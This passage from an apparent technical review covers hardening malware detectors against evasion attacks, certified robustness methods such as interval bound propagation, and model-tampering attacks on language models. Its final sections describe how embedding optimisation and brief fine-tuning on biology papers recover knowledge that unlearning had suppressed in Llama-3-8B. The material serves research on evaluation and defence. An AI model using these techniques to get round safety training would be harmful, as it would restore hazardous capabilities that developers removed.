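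The older attack inserts real code from real apps, so training on it used only feasible changes. It protected less well because the attack kept choosing code from a small part of the collection. PDF detectors hardened on EvadeML similarly failed against other realizable attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also found that attackers from earlier training rounds often failed against the retrained detector, but newly trained ones found other ways to evade it. They concluded that knowing which changes an attacker can make isn't enough for defense.

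Hardening on REPLICANT made ordinary detection worse at first. In the first month after training, it lowered F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8, while training on the older attack lowered it only to 77.3. Over three years, however, the detectors hardened on REPLICANT held up slightly better than the unhardened ones, perhaps because the altered samples resembled some later malware.

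McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on each fragment's calculated effect, without rebuilding the apps. If the fragments have side effects like those Scano and colleagues measured for the older attack, some rebuilt apps would have feature vectors outside the set the detectors trained on.

### What happened when attackers gained new fragments

McFadden and colleagues also tested attackers that had fragments the defender didn't train on. They hardened detectors using half of the collection and attacked them with the same half. Then, without retraining the detectors, they gave the attacker another 10% of the full collection at a time until it had all the fragments.

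| Hardened on | Success of REPLICANT with the training half | Success of REPLICANT with all fragments |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Older attack | 49.5% | 96.1% |

The detectors hardened on REPLICANT did better than the others at every stage, but their lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5. Once the attacker had twice as many fragments, they stopped fewer than one attack in ten, down from more than nine in ten. The older attack had succeeded 14.6% of the time against detectors hardened on REPLICANT and 26.6% against the others, but it ended up about equally successful against both.

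The five-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the defender knows that attackers can add $c$ and $d$, but not that they can add $e$. Training against every combination of $c$ and $d$ could produce the rule

$$2a+2b-0.5c-0.5d-3e-1.5$$

The malware initially scores 2.5, and it scores 1.5 after the attacker adds both $c$ and $d$, so the detector catches it. Adding $e$ alone lowers the score to −0.5, and the malware passes. Training did not penalize the rule for relying on $e$, which may be a good sign of a benign file in ordinary data.

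Like the fragments used in training, the held-out fragments come from benign apps and only turn features on. A defender could have covered the held-out fragments without knowing about them in advance by training on vectors in which any feature may turn on. The rule of training only on feasible changes would have excluded many of those vectors because they match no combination of known fragments. McFadden and colleagues didn't try this wider set. Training on it might have lowered accuracy on benign apps, or the set might have been too large to search well.

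### The defender's list is an estimate

A defender who wants to train on all feasible changes has to list them. That list is only an estimate of $R(x)$, based on what researchers know today, and it may leave some out.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't let the attacker remove entries from a report, because that would require rewriting the malware's source code, and they treat all source code changes as out of scope. One reason they give is that there may be no limit to the number of ways to write a program that does the same thing. But their threat model includes people who write malware, and those people have the source code. They could remove an entry by rewriting the program to avoid a suspicious system call, a change that the training treats as impossible.

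The Android list has a similar gap, since Scano and colleagues' attack can also remove features. McFadden and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates depend on the fragments they used and aren't an upper bound on what attackers can achieve. They consider finding the strongest set of changes to still be an open problem.

Training on an over-approximation, which includes changes attackers can't make, may reduce accuracy on ordinary files, but a defender can measure that loss before deployment. The weakness of an under-approximation may go unnoticed until someone uses a change that the list left out. A defender can look for this weakness in advance by repeating McFadden and colleagues' test, training on part of the list and attacking with the rest. Holding out a whole kind of edit, such as renaming classes, would be a harder test than holding out more fragments of a familiar kind.

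### Can the defender keep the list up to date?

One reply is that the defender can add new changes as they appear and retrain. McFadden and colleagues recommend this and compare it to the regular retraining that malware detectors already need as software evolves.

They also tested updating the detectors to adapt to new malware, selecting 400 new apps each month and retraining on them. Ordinary retraining kept the detectors accurate but undid part of their hardening. In another version, they also ran a round of REPLICANT on the newly collected malware and added the results to the training data. The table gives averages over three years, with the white-box attack.

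| Detector | F1 over time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening, with attacks in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Running the attack during each update preserved nearly all of the protection, with almost no loss of accuracy. But McFadden and colleagues trained the attackers in this test only once, against the original detectors, and didn't let them adapt or gain new fragments. Hardening alone held these attackers to a 0.1% success rate, whereas attackers with full access to the hardened detectors had succeeded 9.9% of the time. The result shows that a detector can keep its protection while it learns about new malware, but not that updating can keep up with an attacker whose methods are also changing.

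Updating works best when the defender can find new changes as easily as the attacker can. This is plausible for fragments from benign apps, because both sides can collect them from the same app stores. It is less plausible for a new way of hiding code, which the defender may learn about only after someone has used it. Attacks that use it can succeed until the defender notices them, works out how the new method affects the features, and retrains.

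### When the search finds no evasive program

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, raises a different objection to training on real malware variants, which is that the search for them may find nothing useful. Let $V(m)$ be all the working variants of a malicious program $m$, and let $D$ be a detector that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for benign. An attack needs a member of

$$\{m'\in V(m) : D(m')=0\}$$

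A program may have no variant that evades a given detector. Even when such a variant exists, no fixed number of search steps guarantees that an algorithm will find one for every program and detector.

Both claims are correct, but they have limited implications. An empty set means the detector already catches every working variant of that program, which is what a defender wants. The claim about search steps concerns the worst case over all possible detectors. For any deterministic search with a fixed limit, such as 1,000 steps, one can construct a detector that flags every variant the search tries and passes one the search never reaches. This doesn't establish how often searches fail on the detectors people use.

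A failed search can still produce training data. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues added altered reports to their training data even when the attacker had reached its limit without evading the detector. The problem is more serious for Rullo, who aims to help a detector recognise new variants of a malware family when only a few samples exist. This requires varied examples of the family, even if the detector catches most of them.

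Rullo also measured how often searches failed, by applying 11 attacks to five programs from each of 57 Windows malware families. The target was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Most of the attacks failed on between 44% and 99% of the programs, but the best failed on 3.5%, and for 1.7% of the programs, all 11 failed. Together, the attacks produced 4,336 evasive variants from 285 programs, or about 15 per program. The paper gives the combined yield as 1.383 per program, but that is the average for a single attack. Rullo didn't run the variants to check that they still worked, so the number of usable ones may be lower.

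Phantomware avoids the search by creating vectors that correspond to no program. It starts from benign files, choosing some that lie close to the malware family in the detector's internal representation and others at the outer edges of the benign group. It then moves each one towards the malware:

$$\tilde m = g+\alpha\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the benign file's vector, and $Δ$ points from the average of the chosen benign files towards the average of the malware family, with more weight on the dimensions that best separate the two. The method picks $α$ at random between 0.1 and 1, labels the result malicious, and retrains only the detector's final layer. A small $α$ leaves the result close to a real benign file's vector, so the method has the problem of wrong labels.

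Retraining with 50 of these vectors per family raised the number of new variants caught from 510 to 558 out of 570. It also raised the false-positive rate from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Training on variants from the 11 attacks gave similar detection except for five families, where Phantomware did better. It also pushed the false-positive rate above 10% for three families. Generating the data for one family took about 655 minutes with the 11 attacks and about six with Phantomware. In this experiment, examples that no real program could produce were at least as useful for training as modified programs.

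The evidence on deliberate evasion is weaker. Rullo reports that the retrained detector caught 1,886 of 1,961 evasive programs, but the attacks had targeted the original detector. Such attacks can be much easier to catch than those of an attacker who adapts. When McFadden and colleagues took samples that had evaded one Android detector and tested them on others, 43.3% evaded detection, compared with 78.8% when the attacker could keep modifying each sample and querying the new detector.

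## Proved bounds from over-approximation

In certified robustness, researchers enclose every input an attacker could submit in a larger, simpler set and prove that the model is correct on all of it. A certified bound is the proved limit on the model's worst performance. Impossible points in the larger set don't invalidate the bound, because the set satisfies the containment condition by construction. Researchers calculate the bound instead of searching for the worst point.

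Because an over-approximation includes impossible points, the proof can fail even when the model is robust. Training a model so that such proofs succeed usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps two numbers for each unit in a network, a lower and an upper limit on the unit's value. It works as follows:

1. Write down limits for each input number. If an attacker can change each pixel of an image by up to ε, the limits are $x-ε$ and $x+ε$.
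2. Compute limits for the next layer's weighted sums, assuming that every input takes its least favourable value.
3. Apply the activation function to both limits. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Repeat up to the output, and check that the correct class still wins when its score is as low as the limits allow and the other scores are as high as they allow.

For a unit with weights $w_i$, a constant $b$ and inputs between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lower limit in step 2 is

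$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i+b$$

The upper bound uses the same formula with $l_i$ and $u_i$ swapped. Each layer's bounds account for every value within the previous layer's bounds, so the final bounds hold for every input in the original set.

Suppose an input $x$ between 0 and 1 feeds two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that both equal $x$. The output is $h_1-h_2+0.5$, and a positive output is correct. The true output is always 0.5, so no attack on $x$ can succeed. IBP bounds each hidden unit separately between 0 and 1, so it allows every point in a square, including (0,1), which no $x$ produces. The output at (0,1) is −0.5, which is IBP's lower bound, so certification fails.

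The bound is sound because the true output lies between the computed limits of −0.5 and 1.5, but it is loose. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the lower limit would be 0.5 and certification would succeed, even though the square would still contain the impossible points.

Failing to certify an input therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), an early work on such enclosures, notes that its method detects every adversarial example but may also flag harmless inputs. The method's bounds loosen as the budget grows, because more hidden units can then switch between zero and a positive value.

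Methods such as CROWN could certify the example because they express the hidden units in terms of $x$ before computing limits, so the output becomes $x-x+0.5$, which is exactly 0.5. They take more computation than IBP. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) compared eight certification methods on 32 networks and found that the methods that take the least computation, including IBP, were far less precise on most of them.

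Changing the network would also work. If the output ignored both hidden units and simply returned 0.5, it would be the same for every $x$, and IBP would compute it exactly. Certified training looks for weights like these by minimising an upper limit on the loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds. The true worst-case loss lies between the two:

$$\text{loss found by an attack}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(x')\;\le\;\text{loss computed by IBP}$$

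### Certificates for word substitution

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applies IBP to text. The attacker may replace any number of words in a film review, each with one of at most eight similar words from a fixed list. The median review has about 10³¹ variants, far too many to check individually.

For each word, the method draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its substitutes, then propagates these boxes through the network. Suppose "film" had the vector (0,0) and its only substitute, "movie", had (1,1). The box would also contain (0,1) and (1,0), which belong to no word. A certificate for the whole box still covers both real words.

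Jia and colleagues compared three ways of training a convolutional network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table gives the share of 1,000 test reviews that the network classified correctly under a genetic attack and the share that IBP certified.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Standard, plus random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
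| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. For the network trained with IBP, the columns are within a percentage point of each other. For the one trained on random substitutions, the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, so the certificate is almost uninformative for a network whose training didn't prepare it for IBP.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. But after training, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took more than three hours.

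The training worked partly because Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before the method draws the boxes. This let the network learn an arrangement in which the boxes fit the words more closely. Without the layer, no network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews. A simpler defence would give all similar words the same vector, but "good" and "terrible" would then share one, because chains of similar words link 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group.

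The certificate covers only the listed substitutions, not added sentences, rephrasing or misspellings. The method also works poorly on deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not get a usable IBP result for BERT, a transformer language model, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

### Training on hidden points inside an enclosure

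Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev combined enclosures with adversarial training in a method called COLT. As *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) describes it, COLT searches for the worst point inside an enclosure of a hidden layer's possible values, and trains the network on that point. The enclosure is a zonotope, a shape with a centre $a$ and a matrix $A$ that stretches a cube:

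$$C=\{a+Ae \;:\; e\in[-1,1]^m\}$$

Training proceeds one layer at a time. It first attacks the input, as in ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer, attacks points in the enclosure of that layer's output, and trains the remaining layers. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) uses the same scheme.

In the two-unit example, $x=0.5+0.5e$, and both hidden units equal $0.5+0.5e$ with the same $e$. The zonotope is the line segment from (0,0) to (1,1), so it contains no impossible points. Zonotopes become loose when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, because they can't represent the bend in the function exactly. The search may then find hidden points that no input produces.

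*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* found that strong hidden attacks are easy to find when the enclosure is loose, and that training to reduce the loss on them doesn't guarantee a tighter enclosure. Its method therefore includes the size of the over-approximation in the training objective.

### Why tighter enclosures can train worse models

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) examines evidence that training with tighter enclosures often gives worse results, even though they contain fewer impossible points. The researchers trained the same network with several kinds of enclosure to recognise handwritten digits and measured the share of images they could certify. They scored each enclosure's tightness by how much it certifies on an ordinarily trained network.

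| Enclosure used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so on any fixed network it certifies every image that IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues prove that training with hBox would do at least as well as training with IBP if training always found the best possible weights. In practice hBox did worse, so the difficulty must be in finding good weights.

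They attribute this to two properties of the training loss. For some enclosures, including CROWN and hBox, the loss can jump as the weights change. When a ReLU's input ranges from −1.01 to 1, CROWN uses 0 as the lower limit on its output. When the range is −0.99 to 1, CROWN uses the input itself, which can be as low as −0.99. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the bound that the gradient does not reflect. For other enclosures, the loss depends on the weights in a highly non-linear way, which also hinders gradient descent. The IBP loss has neither problem.

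This applies to the enclosure used in training. Once the weights are fixed, a tighter method can only help certification, so researchers now commonly train with interval bound propagation (IBP) and certify with a more precise method.

### Certified training in 2026

Recent methods minimise a weighted mix of the loss that an attack finds and the upper bound that IBP computes, rather than the upper bound alone. The mix isn't a bound on the true worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

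AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), uses a mix of this kind. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a second network with the same design to match the teacher's output probabilities even when its own inputs are under attack. The IBP term keeps the second network's bounds tight and needs little weight. In one experiment, as the term's share fell from 5% to 0.05%, certified accuracy first rose and then dropped sharply.

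The table compares the AD-CERT network, the teacher and a network trained with IBP on two sets of small photographs. The budget is the largest change allowed to each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255. Melis and colleagues took the IBP figures from an earlier benchmark.

| Images and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
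| CIFAR-10, 2 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | IBP | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | IBP | 48.51% | – | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | IBP | 26.77% | – | 19.82% |
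| TinyImageNet, 1 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The teachers' certified accuracy is a rough estimate, based on a verifier that failed to prove robustness on the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each. Its failure doesn't mean that attacks on those images exist. At the larger CIFAR-10 budget, a developer who chose the AD-CERT network over the teacher would lose about 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and 5 points under the strongest attack tried, but would gain a proof that also covers untried attacks.

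Mixing the losses helped much more at small budgets than at large ones. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certified 9 percentage points more than IBP at the smaller budget, but less than one point more at the larger. A network designed to limit how fast its output can change did better at the larger budget, certifying 40.39%.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also found that progress at larger budgets had stalled. They gave four methods the same amount of automated tuning and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy that each could reach. At the larger CIFAR-10 budget, all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed to the best set of trade-offs. At smaller budgets, the newer methods were clearly ahead and did better than earlier papers had reported.

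The percentage of test images certified as robust probably overstates the percentage of new images that could be certified. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. When the team tuned on separate images, every method's results got worse. Each certificate is still a valid proof about its own image.

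Verification also takes a lot of computation. Checking the best networks from one method at the smaller CIFAR-10 perturbation budget took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. These seven-layer networks are tiny by current standards. Exact verification is NP-hard, so its running time can grow exponentially with network size.

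### Malware detectors that are robust by design

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* sets no limit on the number of changes an attacker can make, because malware can carry any amount of extra content. Instead, it assumes that the attacker has the compiled Windows program but not its source code, as may happen when criminals rent malware.

Its 40 hand-picked features are meant to be ones such an attacker can only increase. They include the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. Some record signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature, so that removing the signature increases a feature instead of decreasing one. The features exclude proportions because an attacker can lower a proportion by adding content. For example, if 10 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values halves that value's share.

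The classifier must be monotonic, meaning that its malware score never falls when a feature rises. Any edit available to the attacker leaves each feature the same or higher, so no edit can lower the score, and a program that the classifier flags stays flagged after any number of edits.

This proof is also an over-approximation, because it covers every vector whose features are all at least as high as the original's, including many that match no program. The lowest score in this unbounded set is always at the original vector, so no search is needed.

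The five-feature example shows why this reduces accuracy. A monotonic rule can't subtract points for the harmless features $c$, $d$ and $e$, so it might become $2a+2b-1.5$. The malware scores 2.5 whatever the attacker adds. But if a benign program also had $a$ and $b$, the rule would flag it, even if $c$, $d$ and $e$ were clear evidence that it was harmless.

The paper tested detectors on its own feature set and on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. It ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table gives each detector's AUC and the share of programs it still caught under all eight attacks.

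| Detector | Features | AUC | Resisted all attacks | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% | no |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% | no |
| Random forest | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% | no |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% | no |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% | yes |
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% | yes |

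The chosen features alone gave most of the measured robustness. Making the boosted trees monotonic stopped the last two of the 200 programs, but lowered the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%. At the lower AUC, a random benign file outscores a random malicious one nearly a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't report how much malware each detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the practical loss in detection is unknown, though probably large.

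Monotonic trees on EMBER did no better than ordinary ones because attackers can lower many EMBER features. The proof has the same weakness if its assumption about the attacker is wrong. Someone with the source code could remove imported functions, which would lower one of the 40 features, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The paper says defenders must update their analysis as attackers' abilities change.

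The paper also proposes ERDALT, which uses example attacks to learn which combinations of features can't decrease. For instance, replacing a call to the Windows function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx lowers one count and raises the other, but their sum stays the same, so a monotonic classifier can safely use the sum. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER and resisted 96.0% of attacks. Its guarantee would hold only if the training data included the effect of every possible edit, so the paper calls ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

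### An enclosure of real inputs and a ball around an activation

All these proofs start from a stated set of real inputs or edits, such as pixel changes, synonyms or additions to a program. The size and shape of the enclosure follow from that set. If testers instead use a ball around an activation, they choose its radius themselves, and the ball may not contain the activations of other inputs the attacker could send.

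In the two-unit example, the input $x=0.5$ produces the hidden point (0.5, 0.5). A ball of radius 0.5 around it contains impossible points such as (0.5, 0.9), but leaves out (0,0) and (1,1), which the inputs 0 and 1 produce. A proof that the output is correct throughout the ball would not cover those two inputs. The square from IBP also contains impossible points, but it includes every point that the inputs can produce.

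A ball in feature space can support a certificate if its radius corresponds to a known distance in input space. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) uses a feature map that stretches distances by at most a known factor $K$. A proof over a ball of radius $r$ in feature space then covers every input within $r/K$ of the original. In the example, the map from $x$ to $(x,x)$ stretches distances by √2, so the ball of radius 0.5 covers inputs between about 0.15 and 0.85.

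Malware feature extractors rarely have a known limit of this kind. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) certify a Windows detector by making 50 randomly altered copies of a program's feature vector, with some groups of features blanked out and noise added to others. The detector classifies each copy, and the majority label becomes the decision. They use the size of the majority to derive a radius in feature space within which the decision should not change. They aim to protect against tools that rewrite a program's code without changing what it does. However, the certificate covers a rewritten program only if its vector falls within the radius, and the radius does not limit how far a rewrite can move the vector.

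In principle, one could enclose every prompt up to a fixed length by drawing a box around the vectors of the entire vocabulary at each position. But these boxes would be far larger than boxes around a few synonyms, and even with those, IBP's bounds were too loose to use on BERT. No method described here comes close to certifying a modern chatbot against arbitrary prompts.

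## Embedding and activation attacks as stress tests of language models

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot will withstand every prompt, so testers attack it and count how often it fails. They can attack with text, or they can change the model's embeddings or activations directly. Most users can't make direct changes, just as a malware author can't use a feature vector that matches no file, but some attackers can make the same changes as the tester.

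### Who can change an embedding

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can only send text, but someone who has downloaded the model can feed any vectors they like into its first layer. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues use this access to optimise embeddings to get round the safety training of open models and to recover knowledge that developers had tried to remove.

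The reachable set therefore depends on the attacker's access as well as on the prompt. Suppose a test moves the embeddings of a harmful request by up to ε. Someone who holds the model's weights can make every change in the test, but can also move the embeddings further or retrain the model, so a pass is weak evidence of safety against them. For someone who can only send text, the tested and reachable sets barely overlap, because the test leaves out most of what they can do, such as adding a paragraph of context or spreading the request over several messages.

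Some attackers have access between these extremes. A developer may sell a fine-tuning service, which continues a model's training on examples the customer supplies. The customer can change the weights this way but can't set an embedding. An attacker who steals a closed model's weights immediately gains the same access as with an open model.

### Loading a model beyond its intended use

Embedding attacks measure a real threat to open models, but it is less clear whether they help evaluate a model that outsiders can reach only through text. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that they do in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

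Che and colleagues point out that testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst behaviour a prompt could cause, because there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. They therefore borrow the engineering principle of testing safety-critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those the systems will meet in use. Engineers design buildings, for example, to bear several times the expected load. For language models, Che and colleagues propose "model tampering attacks", which change the activations or the weights.

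In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the paper's lead researchers, advised cautious evaluators to run fine-tuning attacks even on closed models. He also suggested that a closed model's resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

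The comparison with buildings works well for a single kind of attack. Just as a floor that holds 500 kilograms per square metre also holds 200, a model that behaves correctly throughout a ball of radius 2 around an embedding also does so throughout the ball of radius 1, which lies inside it.

The stress-test analogy works less well across different kinds of attack. Just as a load test doesn't show whether a building would survive a fire, testing small changes to a short prompt's embeddings doesn't show whether a model would resist a long, cleverly worded prompt. Robustness is guaranteed to carry over only if the tested changes include the other attack, and a ball around one prompt's embeddings doesn't contain the embeddings of most other prompts. Also, people who write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) look for attacks the testers left out, whereas the load on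 a building doesn't seek out its weakest beam.

Engineers also know roughly what a safety factor of three means, because they can measure the expected load and the material's strength in the same units, but nobody knows how many times worse than a prompt an embedding attack of a given size is. Using tampering attacks as a stand-in for prompts therefore requires evidence from experiments that run both on the same models.

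### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues ran such an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. With one more model that other researchers had published, this gave 65 models.

They measured hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An attack succeeds to the extent that it raises an unlearned model's score.

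Five of the 11 attacks changed only the text of the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- The embedding attack shifts the embeddings of a fixed sentence that precedes each question.
- The activation attack does the same to the activations in the model's fifth layer.
- Pruning removes the 15% of weights that seem least important.
- Benign fine-tuning trains the model briefly on ordinary encyclopedia text.
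- Two adversarial fine-tuning attacks train it briefly on biology papers. One updates all the weights, and the other, called LoRA, updates a small set of added ones.

The embedding and activation attacks had a distance limit and had to use the same perturbation for every question. A perturbation tailored to one question could simply force the right answer, but one that raises scores on many questions has more likely recovered knowledge that was still in the model.

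To compare the unlearning methods, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score, which rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost general ability:

$$\text{score}=\frac{(\text{drop in WMDP-Bio})-(\text{drop in general ability})}{0.70-0.25}$$

A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio and has lost no general ability. One of the methods, random misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on other text. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.06, so its unlearning score is 0.38/0.45, or 0.84.

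The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. The second RMU row adds latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations during training so it learns to resist such changes. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes the activations for hazardous topics in unrelated directions. TAR trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker.

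| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The other four methods ended between 0.64 and 0.71 under the best tampering attack, so most of the unlearned models recovered nearly all of the original model's knowledge. TAR was the exception, but it had also damaged the model, whose score on a test of written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

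Latent adversarial training made the unlearning less complete and hardly changed how much an attacker could recover. The model that had it scored higher than the RMU model under every attack, but it also scored higher before any attack. The best tampering attack added 0.31 to the RMU model's score and 0.32 to the other's, and the best text attack added 0.08 and 0.07. The comparison is a poor test of what the method is for, because the method simulates changes to activations, and both tampering figures probably came from fine-tuning, which was especially effective in this experiment.

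### Predicting prompt attacks and over-estimating them

A stress test can be useful because it predicts which models are weak or because it gives a cautious over-estimate of how weak they are, and a test can do one without the other. Suppose that prompts raise the scores of three models by 4, 10 and 20 percentage points. An embedding attack that raised them by 2, 5 and 10 points would rank the models correctly but underestimate every increase. A fine-tuning attack that raised them by 31, 30 and 32 points would overestimate every increase and be nearly useless for telling the models apart.

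Che and colleagues found that success on the embedding attack, the activation attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated with success on the text attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning gave a cautious over-estimate of how well text attacks would do. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

Tampering results can greatly overestimate what text attacks achieve. The best text attack raised the score of the representation-rerouting model by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A stronger text attack might have raised it further, but an evaluator who relied on the tampering result would expect prompts to undo almost all of the unlearning. Representation rerouting also did better than RMU against text attacks but worse against tampering, much as the Android detectors changed places between the feature-space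 and real-app tracks.

Che and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning on biology papers brings back old knowledge instead of teaching the model new facts. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step is far too little training to teach a model hazardous biology. The knowledge must have remained in the weights, where a prompt might conceivably reach it too.

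The details of their main claim, about how little training is needed, are less certain. They write that all the fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. The tampering attacks still generally took much less computation than the strongest text attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known text attack, used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, compared with 600 forward and 600 backward passes for the embedding attack.

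Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks give an evaluator useful information beyond what text attacks provide. They fitted linear regressions to predict the result of the worst text attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks, and checked the predictions on unlearning methods left out of the fit. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The five most accurate three-attack combinations all included a tampering attack, and two included the embedding attack. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of the average text attack result.

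This makes sense because the text attacks' success rates were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so one text attack's success rate is a good guide to another's. Che and colleagues suggest that the regression understates the value of tampering attacks, because real evaluators may have to worry about text attacks that are much less like the known ones.

### Why the models move together

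Che and colleagues also asked how many separate kinds of weakness the 11 attacks exposed. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. They take this to suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, evaluators could learn about unknown attacks from known ones.

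A small number is also to be expected for less interesting reasons. Five of the 11 columns are text attacks that nearly duplicate one another. The 65 models also come from only eight training methods, with eight versions saved from each run. Early in a run, the model has forgotten little, so there is little for any attack to recover, and that amount grows as the run continues. Some of the correlation between attacks therefore probably reflects how far the unlearning had gone, regardless of how each attack works. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving less weight to models with low unlearning scores, and they caution that the models are not independent data points.

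The main pattern also separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others, so the attacks that gave the cautious over-estimate are the least like prompts. This weakens the comparison with buildings, where the test load and the everyday load act on the structure in the same way.

### Attacks that the researchers had not seen

A stress test is meant to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues tried to imitate this with a text attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the researchers affiliated with the institute could see the attack. The correlations were weaker against it. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still clearly predicted its success, but they don't list the embedding and activation attacks among the clear predictors. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the institute's attack on 60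 of the 65 models, down from 64.

With only five exceptions in 65, fine-tuning remains a sensible cautious estimate. But the exceptions show that its result isn't guaranteed to be higher than what prompts can achieve, because a few steps of training don't produce every behaviour that some prompt could.

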